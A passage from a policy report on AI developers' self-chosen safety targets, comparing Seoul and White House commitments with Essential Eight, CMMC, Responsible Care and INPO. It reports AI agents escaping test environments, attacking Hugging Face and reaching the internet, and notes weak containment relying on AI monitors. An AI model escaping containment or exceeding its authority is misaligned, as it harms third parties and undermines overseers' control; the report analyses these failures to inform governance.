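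The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping the original wording. For example, the promise to protect models from theft became three questions about a company's cybersecurity for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its programme for detecting disloyal insiders, and its limits on which staff could access the weights. A company earned a point only if its own published material showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored all 480 answers separately. They agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

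The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The companies that signed first also scored higher than those that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing business practices fitted the commitments better. If so, they earned part of their score for things they would have done anyway.

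Companies did best on content provenance, which means marking or tracing AI-generated material. They averaged 92%, but half of them didn't make audio or image models and so earned points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Without the four questions on provenance, the overall average falls to about 47%.

The companies did worst on the security of model weights. Eleven earned no points for it, and no company earned all three. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits their results for individual companies.

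A company that scored zero for security may still have kept its promise, because it may have good defences but withhold the details to avoid helping thieves. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for the eight companies that scored zero for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because such a reward won't attract many reports unless the company publicises it.

Earning a point doesn't prove much either, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even if a company also worked against the same goal. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms stops some abuse from being detected. Nobody had scored the companies before they signed the commitments, so the scores also can't show whether the commitments changed their behaviour.

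None of the 30 questions covered whether a company could contain a model during a test. OpenAI had the best score of the sixteen companies. About eighteen months after the scoring period ended, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

Many of the White House commitments failed because nobody had defined what they required. The companies promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams, and only Google and Inflection earned the point for it. Whether the other fourteen broke that promise depends on what "empower" means, which the White House never explained. It also didn't set up any way to monitor the companies. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They also suggest that each company could report on its progress six months after signing.

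### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The pledge companies made in Seoul in May 2024 was easier to check because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, which took place in France in February 2025 (Emerging Technology Observatory, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

This deadline seems to have worked quite well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, count at least twelve companies with frameworks and write that the number more than doubled during 2025. That means about five companies at most had one when the year began. By March, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven, although xAI's was still a draft. At least half of those eleven must have appeared within about three months of each other, without any threat of a fine.

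Eight of the twenty companies that eventually signed missed a clear target. They still had no framework in November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI).

Besides publishing a document, the signatories pledged to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, judged in February 2025 that most of the original sixteen signatories had not met every part of the pledge. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) names Meta and xAI, which had published frameworks, and Mistral, which hadn't.

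The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records what each framework contains, which makes a similar count possible.

| What the company had done by December 2025 | Signatories, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | 12 |
| Set capability thresholds | 9 |
| Stated conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Stated conditions for halting development | 8 |
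| All of the above | 6 |

The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Cohere's framework had neither thresholds nor conditions for halting anything. Even a framework with all of these elements may not commit its developer to much. Stelling and colleagues found that vague wording often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

### How the frameworks changed

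The Seoul pledge allows companies to change their approach if they explain the changes publicly. No one seems to have published a count of how many revisions made frameworks stricter and how many made them weaker. Such a count would be hard to interpret because a single revision often does both. Anthropic's revision of February 2026, for example, weakened its promise to pause but added regular risk reports. The clearest changes have gone in both directions. Anthropic's revision of October 2024 gave it more freedom to lower its safeguards if rivals were careless, while Google DeepMind's revision of September 2025 made its commitments less dependent on what rivals did.

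OpenAI made its rules considerably stricter after the July attack. In August it began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework and introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing power it needs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 16 September it published rules for disclosing incidents. Twelve days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. The paper described full safety cases as an aspiration, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

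By November OpenAI could also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. This target is well defined, since anyone with access could time it and the company could aim for 20 seconds next year. But the 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack from Hugging Face, days later, so stopping its agents faster would have made little difference unless it had also noticed them sooner.

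These improvements are substantial, and OpenAI made them faster than most legislatures could have passed a law. They support the claim that a developer can correct its own mistakes quickly. However, OpenAI learned how inadequate its earlier safeguards were from an attack on another company.

### Pauses and a shelved release

The best evidence for self-chosen targets is OpenAI's response to an incident in autumn 2026. On 20 September, one of its models got past the barriers around its training environment and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

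OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported at the time that the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its authority during internal tests. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI gave its own safety standards as the reason for holding the model back and for pausing internal training. No law set the standard that the model failed to meet, so OpenAI gave up revenue to respect a limit it had chosen itself. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is further evidence that developers sometimes hold back voluntarily.

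OpenAI has also given its own models alarming ratings. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. It gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating in November and released it only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI doesn't seem to have talked itself into a lower rating, as Karnofsky feared companies might. However, the rating might help sell GPT-6 Cyber, since its customers want a model that is very good at finding security flaws.

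The public record probably makes developers look more restrained than they are. A company that pauses has good reason to announce it, but one that considers pausing and decides against it usually says nothing.

OpenAI also decided itself when it was safe to resume. The eleven-day pause may have been long enough, but outsiders had no way to check. Outside scrutiny may improve, because on 16 November OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, METR, will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The agreements allow the assessors to publish criticism, but OpenAI still sets its own safety targets.

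OpenAI itself treats its pause as a reason for common standards, not as proof that self-chosen targets are enough. When it proposed industry-wide limits on very capable AI at the end of November, it cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It also complained that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers' standards were comparable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. It would partly base them on a measure of how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models.

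### Agents that escaped from tests

In 2026, AI agents being tested at several developers reached outside systems without authorisation. Developers often disclosed these incidents weeks or months later, and in some cases only after independent researchers found them, according to *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters story in Hindustan Times.

The attack on Hugging Face remains the best-documented incident. It lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the California Attorney General's Office filed in November to open the state's lawsuit against OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack one of 80 known incidents.

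OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. Those disclosures may help OpenAI in court, but they weaken the case for letting developers choose their own targets. If several developers separately chose levels of containment that turned out to be too weak, the problem can't just be one company's culture.

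There is some evidence that OpenAI's target was too low. Under the framework it published in April 2025, a model rated Critical needs safeguards against severe harm even during development. A model with the lower rating of High doesn't need them until release, and before then it needs "appropriate security controls". OpenAI didn't rate any model Critical until September, several weeks after the attack. It had also reduced the safeguards on the models in the July test to measure their full hacking ability. That is a legitimate way to test a model, but it makes strong containment more important.

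California's allegations suggest that OpenAI also missed its target. The state alleges that the company had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. If this is true, OpenAI fell short of a standard it publicly claimed to meet. No court has ruled on the allegations.

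The missing definition may be the biggest problem. An engineer can't work out from "appropriate security controls" or "constant oversight" how much is enough. A defined target might have required staff to notice any agent outside its test environment within ten minutes and shut it down within another five. It would then be obvious whether OpenAI had missed its target, and people could argue about whether ten minutes was too long. Other developers' targets may be just as loose. METR testified to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

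September's incident is more straightforward. OpenAI clearly meant to keep the model off the internet and failed, so it missed its own target. A higher target would have added little, since the existing one already allowed no access. OpenAI needed to test its barriers more thoroughly.

Even a state government has struggled to find out how often this happens. California accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. Whichever account is right, the public can't use the number of disclosed incidents to rank developers, because a company that searches thoroughly for escapes and reports them all will seem worse than one that doesn't search.

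### Would a legal minimum have helped?

California's SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but the law let OpenAI decide how demanding its framework should be. California's lawsuit relies mainly on older state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state may have several reasons for this, but a promise of "appropriate" controls would be hard to enforce under SB 53.

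The next table considers what the laws and bills of the time could have done in each case.

| Case | Main failure | Law or bill at the time | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most White House signatories don't show how they protect model weights, 2023–24 | Undefined target | SB 1047, with outside audits; vetoed in 2024 | Auditors could have checked security that companies kept confidential |
| Eight Seoul signatories have no framework, November 2025 | Missed target | SB 53's duty to publish; in force from January 2026 | Helpful, but only for developers above its size limits |
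| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Undefined target, probably also too low | SB 53, in force; Illinois's SB 315, signed that month with audits from 2028 | SB 53 didn't prevent it; an earlier audit of the test environment might have |
| OpenAI's model reaches the internet, September 2026 | Missed target | As in July | Small, since OpenAI already had the right aim and stopped work without an order |
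| Developers disclose escapes late, 2026 | Undefined duty | SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting critical incidents to the state | Small for escapes that don't count as critical |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, autumn 2026 | None | No law set a level for release | None, because OpenAI held the model back anyway |

An audit would have helped in July only if the auditor had examined how OpenAI ran its tests, as well as the products it sold. An auditor who only compared OpenAI's conduct with its framework might have concluded that the controls were "appropriate". The auditor could have learned much more in an afternoon by releasing a harmless dummy agent outside the test environment and seeing whether anyone noticed. None of the three laws in the table requires a drill like that.

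A modest legal minimum would probably have made the most difference by speeding up reporting. If every developer had to report any escape within 48 hours, whether or not it caused damage, the others could check their own test environments for the same weakness before it led to an attack. Developers can only report the escapes they notice, so a reporting deadline works best alongside a requirement to detect escapes quickly.

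OpenAI now says that its investigations of the July attack and other incidents show that the industry needs stronger standards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers to secure their systems. Meanwhile, companies continue to make voluntary promises. In November, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere endorsed a French-led international declaration that promises early warnings of serious incidents and a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the declaration will never work without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before".

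Many frameworks appeared around the Seoul deadline, which suggests that companies are fairly good at keeping voluntary promises that are specific, public and undemanding. A standard format could make their targets easier to compare, provided that it requires figures, such as the time taken to detect an escape, rather than words such as "appropriate".

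## Self-chosen targets in other industries and the conditions under which they failed

AI developers have been choosing their own safety targets for only about three years. Other industries have longer records, and four of their schemes show how different arrangements turned out.

Australia's Essential Eight is a maturity model for cyber security. Private organisations can use it as they please, but many federal government bodies must reach a set level. In the United States, the Department of Defense created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check its suppliers' claims about their own security. Responsible Care is the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects American nuclear plants on behalf of the companies that run them, and people often cite it as self-regulation that worked.

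| Scheme | Who writes the scale | Who picks the level | Who checks | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential Eight, private organisations | Government cyber agency | The organisation, unless a contract sets a level | Usually the organisation | Usually nobody |
| Essential Eight, federal departments and agencies | Government cyber agency | Federal government | Mostly the body itself | The body's minister, who receives a report |
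| US defence suppliers before CMMC | Federal standards institute | Department of Defense | Mostly the supplier | Justice Department, if it discovers a false claim |
| CMMC as planned | Department of Defense, using the same standards | Department of Defense, contract by contract | Supplier, outside assessor or government, depending on the contract | Department of Defense, by refusing the contract |
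| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Industry association | Association lists the practices; each company largely sets its own pace | The company | Association, in principle |
| INPO | INPO | INPO | INPO, with staff from other plants | Fellow chief executives and the insurer, with a federal regulator behind them |

### A required level that most Australian agencies missed

The Essential Eight is a set of security measures published by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber-intelligence agency. The measures include prompt software updates, regular backups and multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password. An organisation gets a level from 0 to 3 for each measure, and higher levels are meant to stop more skilled attackers. Its overall level is the lowest of the eight.

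Federal agencies originally had to adopt only four of the measures. iTnews' *ACSC reinstates level zero maturity rating in Essential Eight* reports that audits found years of poor compliance even with those four, and that the government then prepared to require all eight. Since 1 July 2022, the government's security policy has required Level 2 from non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which are mainly departments and agencies. Other federal bodies, such as government-owned companies, don't have to reach it.

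The table shows the share of surveyed federal bodies that reached Level 2 or higher overall.

| Year to June | Share at Level 2 or higher | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 19% | Last year before the requirement |
| 2023 | 25% | Requirement in force; ASD made Level 2 somewhat harder |
| 2024 | 15% | ASD made Level 2 much harder |
| 2025 | 22% | No change to the scale |

These figures include credit for substitute measures that offer equivalent protection. Without that credit, the share was 11% in 2022 and 17% in 2023, according to ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2023* (2023).

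The rise in the requirement's first year is mildly encouraging, especially since Level 2 had become harder to reach. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2024* (2024) suggests that the tougher scale may explain the fall in 2024. The old rules had let some bodies count security questions as a second proof of identity, for example, while the new ones demanded a method that resists phishing, so an agency could have lost its level without becoming less secure. The share of bodies at Level 2 for authentication dropped from 54% to 23%, then rose to 34% in 2025.

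Even so, most bodies under the requirement have not met it. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) draws on answers from 101 bodies that had to reach Level 2 and 79 that did not have to. About 40 of these 180 bodies (22%) reached it. Even if all 40 were among the 101, about 60% of the bodies under the requirement would still have missed it three years after it took effect.

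ASD doesn't publish separate results for the two groups, though comparing them would be an unusually direct test of whether requiring a level works better than leaving the choice open. In a third arrangement, South Australian Government agencies report their Essential Eight maturity every year but don't have to reach any particular level.

One reason for the poor results is old technology, which 59% of bodies said had affected their ability to adopt the measures. They mostly kept it because they lacked dedicated funding or a workable replacement, and a requirement wouldn't provide either. There is also little outside pressure. The levels come from the bodies' own survey answers, and in the year to June 2025 ASD sent its experts to assess only seven high-priority bodies. ASD doesn't name the bodies that fall short, because attackers could use the information.

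Agencies look better under the government's wider protective security policy, which itself requires Level 2. ASD (2026) reports that 92% of entities were rated "Effective" overall and 79% for technology security. The two assessments use different methods, but a minister who saw only the 92% figure would have little idea that most agencies were missing the cyber-security requirement.

In October 2026 ASD launched ASD Essentials, a successor to the Essential Eight. Organisations will use both during a transition, and existing obligations stand until regulators change them. Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) describes the new scheme as giving organisations more flexibility in how they achieve security and relying on assessors' expert judgement. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, welcomes the change from ticking boxes to asking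 whether security works, but warns that without standards for the assessors, boards will receive "fully effective" ratings "that nobody can stand behind".

### Defence suppliers who graded themselves

Since 2017, the US Department of Defense has required suppliers that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings, to implement 110 security controls. For the first few years, the department relied largely on suppliers' own statements that they had done so.

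In July 2019 the US Department of Defense's Inspector General published *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks and Systems*. The auditors found that the suppliers they examined had not consistently put the required controls in place. The failings included basic ones, such as weak passwords, missing multi-factor authentication and unfixed known flaws. The department's contracting offices also had no proper process for checking that suppliers had the controls in place.

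CMMC kept the underlying controls and changed how the department verifies them. The department assigns each contract one of three levels, based on the information involved. Suppliers assess themselves at Level 1. At Level 2, which covers the 110 controls, some contracts allow a self-assessment and others require an outside assessor. Government staff assess suppliers at Level 3. The department began requiring self-assessments in November 2025 and planned to require outside assessments a year later. Almost every contract was to include a level by November 2028, according to Purdue MEP's *Understanding the CMMC Phase-In Plan*.

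The outside assessments never became a general requirement. On 13 July 2026 the department suspended that phase, saying that CMMC placed "significant and often prohibitive burdens" on suppliers, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, pointed out that about 100 approved assessors would have to assess about 100,000 companies, according to ITPro's *CMMC phase 2 Is suspended. The liability it created for MSPs isn't* (2026). A certificate lasts three years, so each assessor would have had to complete more than 300 assessments a year.

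The department cited estimates from the federal Small Business Administration that each certification costs a small business $593,800 if it needs an outside assessor and about $388,600 if it can assess itself (MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*). If the two groups of businesses are otherwise similar, dropping the assessor saves about a third of the cost. The remaining cost comes from meeting the standard and documenting it, which the department still requires.

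These estimates also raise doubts about the years of self-attestation. A supplier whose controls had been in place since 2017 should have had little left to pay for in 2026 except the assessment and some paperwork. The estimates may include running costs, but they are at least consistent with the Inspector General's finding that many suppliers had not put the controls in place.

The burden is plainly heavy for very small suppliers. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told a congressional hearing on 18 November that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparing, fixing any problems and paying the assessor. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that he and other witnesses wanted the Pentagon to stop labelling so much information as sensitive, since careless labels can force a company to secure far more than it needs to. Lattie,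 who didn't ask for a lower standard, said the Pentagon's own task force had reached the same conclusion about labelling.

That task force has outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the suspension was still in force at the time of the hearing. Officials have declined to rule out abandoning outside assessment entirely. Meanwhile, a supplier that assesses itself at Level 2 can submit a score only if it is at least 88 out of 110 and none of the more heavily weighted controls is missing (BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* (2026)). The department has therefore kept a required level but again lets suppliers grade themselves.

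Suppliers that lie about their scores still take a legal risk. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim, and whistleblowers can sue on its behalf. ITPro reports that the Justice Department has settled fifteen such cases over cyber security since 2021. On 3 November 2026 the department announced a $13 million settlement with two related aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the government alleged the companies had failed to put required controls in place and had submitted inaccurate assessments, and that it didn't need to point to an actual breach.

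That is a stronger threat than the one AI developers face under California's SB 53, but enforcement is slow. The ILC allegations cover claims for payment going back to January 2018, almost nine years before the settlement. Most false scores probably go undiscovered, unless they are very rare, since there have been fifteen settlements among about 100,000 companies.

### Chemical companies that joined and improved more slowly

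In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical industry launched the Responsible Care program the following year, and the main American trade group, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988. Members accepted six codes on subjects such as pollution, plant safety and transport.

The codes prescribed management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each member graded its own progress on every practice, on a six-step scale from no action to fully in place. This system was in effect a maturity model with self-attestation. The association could expel a member that made no effort, but in practice it relied on persuasion and peer pressure.

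Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000). American factories must report their toxic chemical releases to the federal government every year, whether or not their owners belong to Responsible Care, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's releases with what they would expect from its size and type of business, because large plants release more than small ones.

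Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join. Once the programme was running, members improved more slowly than non-members. Suppose two plants each release 20% more than expected. If the member's plant falls to 12% above and the non-member's to 5% above, both have become cleaner, and the member could truthfully advertise its progress. Only a comparison with the non-member shows that the programme didn't put the member ahead.

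This doesn't prove that joining made companies worse, because the companies that joined already differed from those that didn't. King and Lenox thought the most likely problem was opportunism. A company could benefit from the programme's good reputation without doing much work, and nobody would punish it.

Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later used statistical methods meant to separate the programme's effect from existing differences between companies that join and those that don't. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they found that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. But in a companion study the same year, they found that membership reduced the likelihood of an industrial accident by more than two-thirds.

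The two results are consistent if companies responded to who would bear the harm. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its own workers and leaves no doubt about who was at fault. Routine pollution affects the neighbours, who may never trace an illness to a particular plant. The studies don't test this explanation directly, and the size of the accident effect depends on how well the method corrected for differences between members and non-members. Still, the voluntary programme seems to have worked only for harm that companies largely bore themselves.

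In the mid-2000s the association started to require members to get outside certification, which suggests that it had stopped regarding self-assessment as enough.

### Nuclear plants that graded one another

American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in late 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards and grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

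The standard study is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) by Joseph Rees, a scholar of public policy. The title refers to the industry's shared reputation. After Three Mile Island, power companies believed that another serious accident anywhere could shut down all of their plants, so each had a strong interest in how the worst plant was run. INPO made use of this by presenting the grades to the companies' chief executives at a private meeting, where an executive whose plant had done badly had to face the peers whose businesses it endangered.

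The companies jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants. It expects them to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums. A poor grade can therefore cost a company money as well as embarrass it, long before anything goes wrong. Trout hopes insurance would work similarly for AI developers.

Neither pressure was always enough. INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania during the 1980s, but its owner did little in response. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's leaders soon left. Rees's account suggests that companies took INPO's advice much more seriously once the regulator had shown what could happen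 if they ignored it.

So INPO is poor evidence for letting each company choose its own target. A power company could not pick an easier set of INPO standards or grade its own plant, and it still had to meet the regulator's legal minimum. INPO pushed companies above that minimum. It is more like the single industry body that Thomas proposes for AI than like today's safety frameworks.

It is also hard to say how much INPO improved nuclear safety. Emergency shutdowns of reactors became much rarer in the two decades after Three Mile Island, but the regulator tightened its rules in the same period, and every company joined INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison. INPO and the regulator also both missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which they had been inspecting for years. In 2002 workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's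 lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure.

### When self-chosen targets fail

The four cases point to five conditions that make a self-chosen target likely to fail.

1. The harm falls on outsiders. Responsible Care supports this best, because members seem to have prevented accidents at their own plants while doing worse than comparable companies on pollution.
2. Buyers can't see the level. The Department of Defense is a powerful customer, but it bought from suppliers for years without knowing which of them had secured their systems.
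3. The company grades itself. The Inspector General's audit and the later legal settlements show how far suppliers' statements could depart from their practices.
4. Lowering or missing the target costs nothing. A Responsible Care member that let its progress slip could keep its membership. A nuclear plant that slipped could face higher premiums and an unpleasant meeting.
5. No regulator stands behind the scheme. INPO had one, and at Peach Bottom it needed one.

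There is an encouraging counterexample to the second condition. After the CMMC suspension, the assessment firm Redspin surveyed defence suppliers, and 78.2% said they were still working towards certification or already had it. Only 23.3% of the prime contractors, which hire other suppliers, were relaxing their demands on those suppliers (MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026)). Redspin sells assessments, so it has an interest in this result. But it makes sense that customers would keep asking for a certificate they can check, even after the government stops requiring it.

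Four cases can't show how much each condition matters. Responsible Care in its early years met nearly all five conditions, while INPO met few, so either outcome could have several causes. None of the cases shows that one condition alone is enough to make a target fail.

Two of the conditions also undermine targets that an outside body sets. Australian agencies didn't choose Level 2, but they graded themselves and faced few visible consequences for missing it. American defence suppliers didn't choose their 110 controls either. A legislature that set a minimum for AI developers and then accepted their word that they had met it could expect similar results.

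CMMC's planners understood this and tried to add independent verification, but there were far too few assessors, and many suppliers were too small to afford them. AI regulation would be easier in this respect, because there are few leading developers and they can afford the fees. But auditing one is a much bigger job than checking 110 controls at a machine shop, and few people are qualified to do it.

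Davies has drawn a different lesson from CMMC, that "compliance doesn't equal security". She also complained that the scheme did not cover how to protect a manufacturing line. This is a fair criticism of what the assessors checked, but it applies equally to a supplier that checks itself against the same list.

### How far the comparison goes

Companies in all four industries know more about their failures than AI developers do. Chemical plants report their releases every year, and nuclear plants record each emergency shutdown and faulty valve. King and Lenox could discover that Responsible Care was disappointing only because the government collected the same figures from members and non-members. Nobody collects comparable figures on AI developers, so if a voluntary AI programme were failing in the same way, it might take much longer to find out.

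Nuclear and chemical technology also changed slowly. An INPO team that returned to a plant after ten years would find largely the same reactor, so INPO could improve its standards with experience. AI developers replace their best models within months. Cyber security is closer to AI because attackers keep changing their methods, and the agency in charge had to rewrite its scale twice in about a year. An AI scale that kept pace with the technology would probably produce similar jumps in the results, and each time people would have to work out whether developers had become less safe or the test had become harder.

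American power companies also competed less with one another than AI developers do. In the 1980s most were local monopolies that sold electricity at prices set by state regulators, so a company could lend its best engineers to a plant in another state without losing customers. AI developers sell to the same customers and recruit the same staff, so they have more to lose by opening their work to one another's inspectors.

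## Could an outside body set the right level and keep it current?

An outside body that set minimum levels for AI developers would sometimes get them wrong, because it would know less than the companies and their models would change while it wrote the rules. But a developer that bears only part of the harm it causes also picks the wrong level, so it matters which mistake is worse.

### What a mistake in the floor costs

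In the earlier example, level 5 was best for society, but the developer stopped at level 2 because it would pay for only an eighth of the harm from a disaster. The table shows the total yearly cost to society of safeguards and expected harm with the floor at different levels. Levels 6 and 7 are hypothetical additions to the scale.

| Floor | Yearly cost to society |
|---|---|
| None (developer picks level 2) | $600 million |
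| Level 3 | $400 million |
| Level 4 | $325 million |
| Level 5 | $312.5 million |
| Level 6 | $331 million |
| Level 7 | $366 million |

Setting the floor one level too low would waste $12.5 million a year, and setting it one level too high would waste about $19 million, compared with $287.5 million for having no floor. Even if the regulator misjudged the danger by a factor of four, its floor would be only two levels too high or too low, and society would still be much better off than without one.

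This wide margin depends on every level costing the same. If each level costs twice as much as the one before, level 3 is best, but the developer picks level 1, which costs society $1,050 million a year. A floor at level 4 would lower that to $875 million, but a floor at level 5 would raise it to about $1,610 million. These sums also leave out what people lose when extra safeguards delay a useful model. A regulator that doesn't know what the upper levels cost should therefore be wary of requiring them.

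### Floors that rise with risk

A single floor causes more trouble when developers differ. Suppose a second developer has the same costs and the same chance of a disaster, but its disaster would do one-sixteenth as much harm. Without a floor, it picks level 0, which costs society $125 million a year. That is close to the lowest possible cost, $112.5 million at level 1. A floor at level 5 would make this developer spend $250 million a year to prevent about $121 million of expected harm, raising the total cost to society to about $254 million.

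The floor at level 5 therefore saves $287.5 million for each high-risk developer and wastes about $129 million for each low-risk one. It is worth having only if there are no more than about two low-risk developers for each high-risk one. The next table shows the yearly cost to society of one high-risk developer and different numbers of low-risk ones.

| Low-risk developers | No floor | Level 5 for everyone | Level 5 for high risk, level 1 for low risk |
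|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $725 million | $566 million | $425 million |
| 2 | $850 million | $820 million | $538 million |
| 3 | $975 million | $1,074 million | $650 million |
| 10 | $1,850 million | $2,852 million | $1,438 million |

A lower uniform floor would waste less. With three low-risk developers, requiring level 3 of everyone would cost $897 million, still much more than the $650 million for a floor that rises with risk.

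Someone has to decide which developers are high-risk. Putting a high-risk developer in the lower tier wastes $287.5 million a year, about twice the roughly $141 million wasted by putting a low-risk developer in the higher tier. A regulator with only these two tiers should therefore use the higher one whenever it thinks a developer has more than about a one-in-three chance of being high-risk.

American state laws sort developers mainly by revenue and computing power, which are easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) proposes basing the target for each practice on how much damage a failure could do and how critical the practice is to safety or security. The method is for AI that controls physical machines, such as self-driving cars and robots, and builds on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An auditor checks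 whether a company meets each of the standard's requirements and scores the practice behind it, and fixed rules convert the score into one of five maturity levels. The auditor also rates the potential damage and the practice's criticality, and further rules convert those ratings into a target level.

Surve and colleagues tried the method on an invented company with a fleet of autonomous vehicles. About 90% of the audited items met the standard, but only 34% of those reached the method's high-assurance category. Under other reasonable definitions of that category, the figure ranged from 22% to 46%. These figures are not evidence about real companies, but they illustrate how an organisation can pass an audit with practices too immature for the risk.

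Fixed rules make the target predictable, but people can still dispute the ratings. Surve and colleagues point out that the same ratings always produce the same result, but two auditors might not give the same ratings. A developer that rated its own impact would in effect still be choosing its own target. A general-purpose model is also harder to rate than a car, because one customer may use it to sort email and another to try to attack a hospital. Tests for dangerous capabilities are probably the best available guide, as long as the body setting the floor can check the results.

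### Requiring a plan instead of a result

A regulator that can't say what level is right can still make companies think carefully about it. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described this approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They distinguished three ways to regulate a company:

- The law can prescribe equipment or methods, which works well when companies are similar.
- It can require a result, such as a limit on pollution, which works well when officials can measure the result.
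- It can require the company to study its own risks, plan how to control them and keep records that officials can inspect. This is management-based regulation, and it suits industries in which companies differ and results are hard to measure.

American seafood rules take the third approach. Each processor has to work out where a hazard could arise in its own plant and how to control it, so a company that smokes salmon will write a different plan from one that cans tuna.

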